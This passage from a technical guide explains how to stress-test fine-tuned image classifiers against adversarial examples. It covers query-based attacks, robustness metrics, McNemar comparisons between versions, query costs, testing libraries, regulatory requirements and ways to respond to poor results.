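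Running the parent-based attack first can save many queries. In a test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack alone took an average of 2,317 queries per image. When they first built examples on four substitute models and ran Square Attack only where those examples failed to transfer, the average fell to 117. Both methods succeeded on every image. The saving could be smaller for a heavily retrained classifier, which may share less with its parent. This order also doesn't measure how well Square Attack works alone, but the tester can find out by running it from scratch on 200 random images.

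A tester can't easily know when to stop the gradient steps on the parent. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the substitute almost immediately, but transfer kept improving long afterwards. In a targeted test, running one attack for longer raised its success rate on the tested classifier from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against an adversarially trained classifier, though, transfer peaked after about ten steps, even as the loss on the substitute kept rising. A tester can save the image after, say, 10, 40 and 100 steps and submit all three, which takes three queries instead of one.

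#### Repeating with new random seeds

Random searches don't find the same errors every time. If one run has a 50% chance of finding an existing error on an image, three runs find it 87.5% of the time. The tester should set the number of runs in advance and use it for every version, because extra runs can only add to the failures found.

Three runs on the same 1,000 images give a sample size of 1,000, not 3,000. For statistical tests, each image should have one result, such as "failed in at least one of three runs". The report should also include the spread between single runs, since a wide spread suggests that even three runs missed errors.

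#### Inspecting the failures

Someone who knows the task should then review the failures, looking at each altered image before the original. If the alteration changed the true label, the image doesn't count as a failure. The reviewer should also check the labels of the originals, because a mislabeled photograph can cause a correct answer to be recorded as a failure.

Grouping the failures by original class and predicted class often shows more than the overall failure rate. If 80 of 100 failures are cracked boards photographed under the same lamp, the manufacturer may need better photographs of cracks more than a different training method.

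### Why one metric is not enough

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite order because robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 63% |
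| B | 80% | 25% | 60% |

The attack has a lower success rate against B, but A labels more images correctly both before and after the attack. Out of 1,000 images, A labels 900 correctly before the attack and 630 after it, while B labels 800 correctly before and 600 after. The success rate against B excludes the 200 images B got wrong from the start, which may well be the easiest to attack.

Robust accuracy can also mislead. A third classifier with 63% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of zero would tie with A, so a report should give clean accuracy and both attack metrics.

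### Comparing two versions image by image

Suppose a tester attacks two versions of a classifier on 1,000 images that both label correctly. The old version fails on 310 and the new one on 370. The number of images that both versions fail on matters as much as these totals.

| | New version holds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version holds | 585 | 105 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 265 |

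McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 150 images on which the versions differ. If both were equally vulnerable, about 75 of these would fail only on the old version and 75 only on the new one. The statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

(105 − 45)² / (105 + 45) = 3,600 / 150 = 24.

If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 24 or more about once in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a statistic of only about 8 and an interval from 1.9 to 10.1, because that calculation ignores the fact that the versions agreed on 850 images.

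So the new version very probably fails more often on images of this kind, under this attack and these budgets. The test doesn't identify the cause, because it only compares two finished classifiers. If the developer changed the fine-tuning method between them, another training run with either method might have given a different result. Attributing the difference to the method would take several training runs with each.

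The comparison also leaves out every image that only one version labels correctly. If the new version labels many more unperturbed images correctly, its robust accuracy on the whole test set could still be higher than the old version's, so the report should include that figure too.

#### New failures behind a better average

The 105 images in the table are regressions, and an update can have many regressions even when it improves the average. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the equivalent for ordinary accuracy in *Positive-Congruent Training*, where they call an image a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong.

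Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea of negative flips to attacks. They count a robustness negative flip when an attack finds no error on the old model but a fresh attack finds one on the new model. They compared seven hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,000 images, using a white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images newly failed.

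In one of these updates, the share of images that failed under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, with 126 new failures (6.30% of images) and 144 repairs. The McNemar statistic is only 1.2, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. Another update lowered the share from 40.65% to 36.70%, with 99 new failures and 178 repairs. Its statistic is about 22.5, which is strong evidence of a real improvement.

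Black-box searches make such lists of regressions less reliable, because a search that misses errors at random creates flips even between identical models. Suppose 400 images have an adversarial version and each run finds 80% of them. Two runs on the same classifier would then produce about 64 flips in each direction. McNemar's test still works because the false flips tend to balance, but a developer who investigates the 105 regressions one by one may spend time on some that aren't real. Repeating the search on the old version with new seeds shows how many flips to expect from the search alone.

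### What no failures in 300 images means

If a search finds no errors on 300 images, the failure rate could still be above zero. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the share of such images on which this search would find an error. The probability of finding no errors on 300 images is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same bound.

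This bound applies only to the attack and budgets tested, and only to images from the same source. It doesn't limit the share of images that have an adversarial version. If the search would find an error on only one in three vulnerable images, up to about 3% of images could be vulnerable. On the hardened Swin-L, Square Attack found errors on no more than one in three vulnerable images.

### Plotting success against queries

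A single success rate depends on how many queries the search ran before stopping. The tester should record the query at which each image first failed, then plot the share of all attacked images that have failed against the number of queries, preferably on a logarithmic scale. These invented figures match the totals in the comparison above.

| Queries per image | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
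| 100 | 12% | 6% |
| 300 | 22% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 30.5% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 37% |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would have called the new version more robust. The new version takes longer to attack but has more errors to find. The attack's success rate is still rising at 10,000 queries, so 37% is probably too low. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, although a flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck.

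Their example shows how a fixed query limit can mislead. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded almost every time. A test that stopped there would have made hiding the scores look like strong protection.

One run doesn't always give the whole curve of accuracy against query limit. Square Attack's schedule depends on the limit, so the first 1,000 queries of a longer run differ from a run limited to 1,000. If the lower limit matters, it needs a separate run.

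### Estimating the cost

The cost is the expected number of calls multiplied by the provider's current price per call. Providers often include a free allowance and charge less per call at high volume, and prices in old papers are not a reliable guide. At an average of $1.50 per 1,000 calls, for example, a million calls cost $1,500.

The number of queries depends mostly on the failed searches. In the example, the search fails on 630 images for the new version and uses the full 10,000 queries on each, for a total of 6.3 million. The 370 successful searches average 1,200 queries each and add only 0.44 million. One run therefore takes about 6.7 million queries and costs about $10,000. Three runs on both versions would cost about $60,000. At ten queries a second, one run would take nearly eight days.

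A limit of 1,000 queries would keep each run below a million calls, but it would have given the wrong ranking. Developers can avoid this trade-off by searching on a local copy with the same preprocessing as the service, and paying only to confirm the final images through the real interface. An outside auditor without a copy can run a short search on every image and a long one on a random subset. Both need the provider's permission, since sending thousands of near-identical altered images may break the terms of use or trigger a block.

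### Tools

Three free libraries cover most of this procedure, but none of them is under very active development.

AutoAttack mainly suits testers with white-box access, since a black-box tester can use only its version of Square Attack. According to a 2025 copy of RepositoryStats' *fra31 / auto-attack*, the code last changed two years earlier. This helps keep results comparable over time, but it also means the set has no newer attacks. HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack* is a short guide with a notebook that runs AutoAttack on an image classifier and calculates clean and robust accuracy.

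Foolbox offers gradient-based and label-only attacks for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Its latest release, 3.3.4, dates from 4 March 2024, according to PyUp. On Foolbox's PyPI page, the developers say they test with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, and expect newer versions to work. A quick trial on a small model with known weaknesses is a sensible precaution.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest range of black-box searches, both score-based and label-only. It can wrap any function that returns predictions, so the classifier can be a remote service. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, an older framework, so old test scripts that use either may no longer run.

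According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry, ART versions up to 1.20.1 load model files unsafely in the component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. A malicious model file can run code on the tester's machine. An ordinary test doesn't need that component, but people who test fine-tuned models often download parent models from strangers, so they have good reason to load those files carefully.

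A tester who wants a wider choice of black-box searches can use the BlackboxBench code by Zheng and colleagues. It divides each query attack into four parts: choosing a starting point, querying, proposing a change and deciding whether to accept it. A tester can replace one part without rewriting the rest.

The tester's own code should count the queries, whichever library is used, because one iteration can take a single query in one attack and hundreds in another.

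### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include certain uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components in products already covered by EU safety law. The article explicitly requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The same requirement covers poisoned pretrained components, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

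The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set an epsilon, a query budget or a pass mark. A stress test can be part of the evidence that a system meets the article's robustness requirement, but no particular attack success rate proves it. Annex IV requires providers to document their test procedures, data and metrics, and to keep dated and signed test reports. Testers who wrote down their test decisions before starting will already have much of this.

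NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and lists the searches described here as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. The taxonomy is mainly useful in a test report as a shared vocabulary, because "evasion, black-box, label-only, 10,000 queries" is much more informative than "tested for adversarial robustness".

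### Responding to a bad result

The easiest response is to try an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the classifier saved during training. The peaks in robustness that Li and colleagues found came within the first three epochs, so a developer who saves only one checkpoint per epoch may miss the best version. The developer also needs a separate set of images for choosing the checkpoint, because the best score among, say, 20 checkpoints on the same images is partly luck.

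Changing the fine-tuning method requires retraining, but it may improve robustness. Li and colleagues report that BitFit's robustness peaked higher than that of the other methods and then declined faster, so it probably suits developers who are willing to stop training early. LoRA and Adapter lost robustness slightly more gradually. These results come from one parent model and a white-box attack at 1/255, so they justify trying a method but not assuming it will work.

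Adversarial training on the new task addresses the problem more directly. It lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, and if the parent model was trained normally, it works much better when the size of the allowed image changes increases gradually. It can also create new failures. Angioni and colleagues try to limit these with two penalties on altered images. One keeps the classifier's logits close to those of the improved model it started from, and the other keeps them close to the old version's logits wherever the old version was right.

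Over the ten updates with the most regressions, the penalties cut the share of newly failing images by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply switching to the new model, or fewer than four images in 2,000. Ordinary error fell by 1.62 points, and error under attack rose by 0.29 points.

In the same experiments, a repair aimed only at ordinary accuracy made classifiers more vulnerable to attack. Yan and colleagues' method fine-tunes on unaltered images and keeps the new model close to the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. It reduced ordinary error by an average of 4.62 points but increased error under attack by 15.14. In the worst case, ordinary error fell from 12.89% to 5.35% while error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, an increase that a developer who checked only the ordinary test set would have missed.

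If retraining doesn't help enough, the developer can restrict how the classifier is used. The manufacturer could have a person review every "sound" verdict with a small margin, require a second photograph from another angle, or not use the classifier on boards for medical equipment. Hiding the scores or blocking repeated queries makes an attack harder but doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

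Each of these changes requires another test, with new images and at least one attack not used in the repair. Angioni and colleagues followed part of this rule by training with a one-step attack and testing with a different, 50-step attack. Suppose Square Attack's success rate on the repaired circuit-board classifier falls from 37% to 15%, but a label-only attack still succeeds on 35% of the images. Either the classifier has learned to resist Square Attack specifically, or its scores now misdirect that attack's search. In both cases, most of the errors remain.
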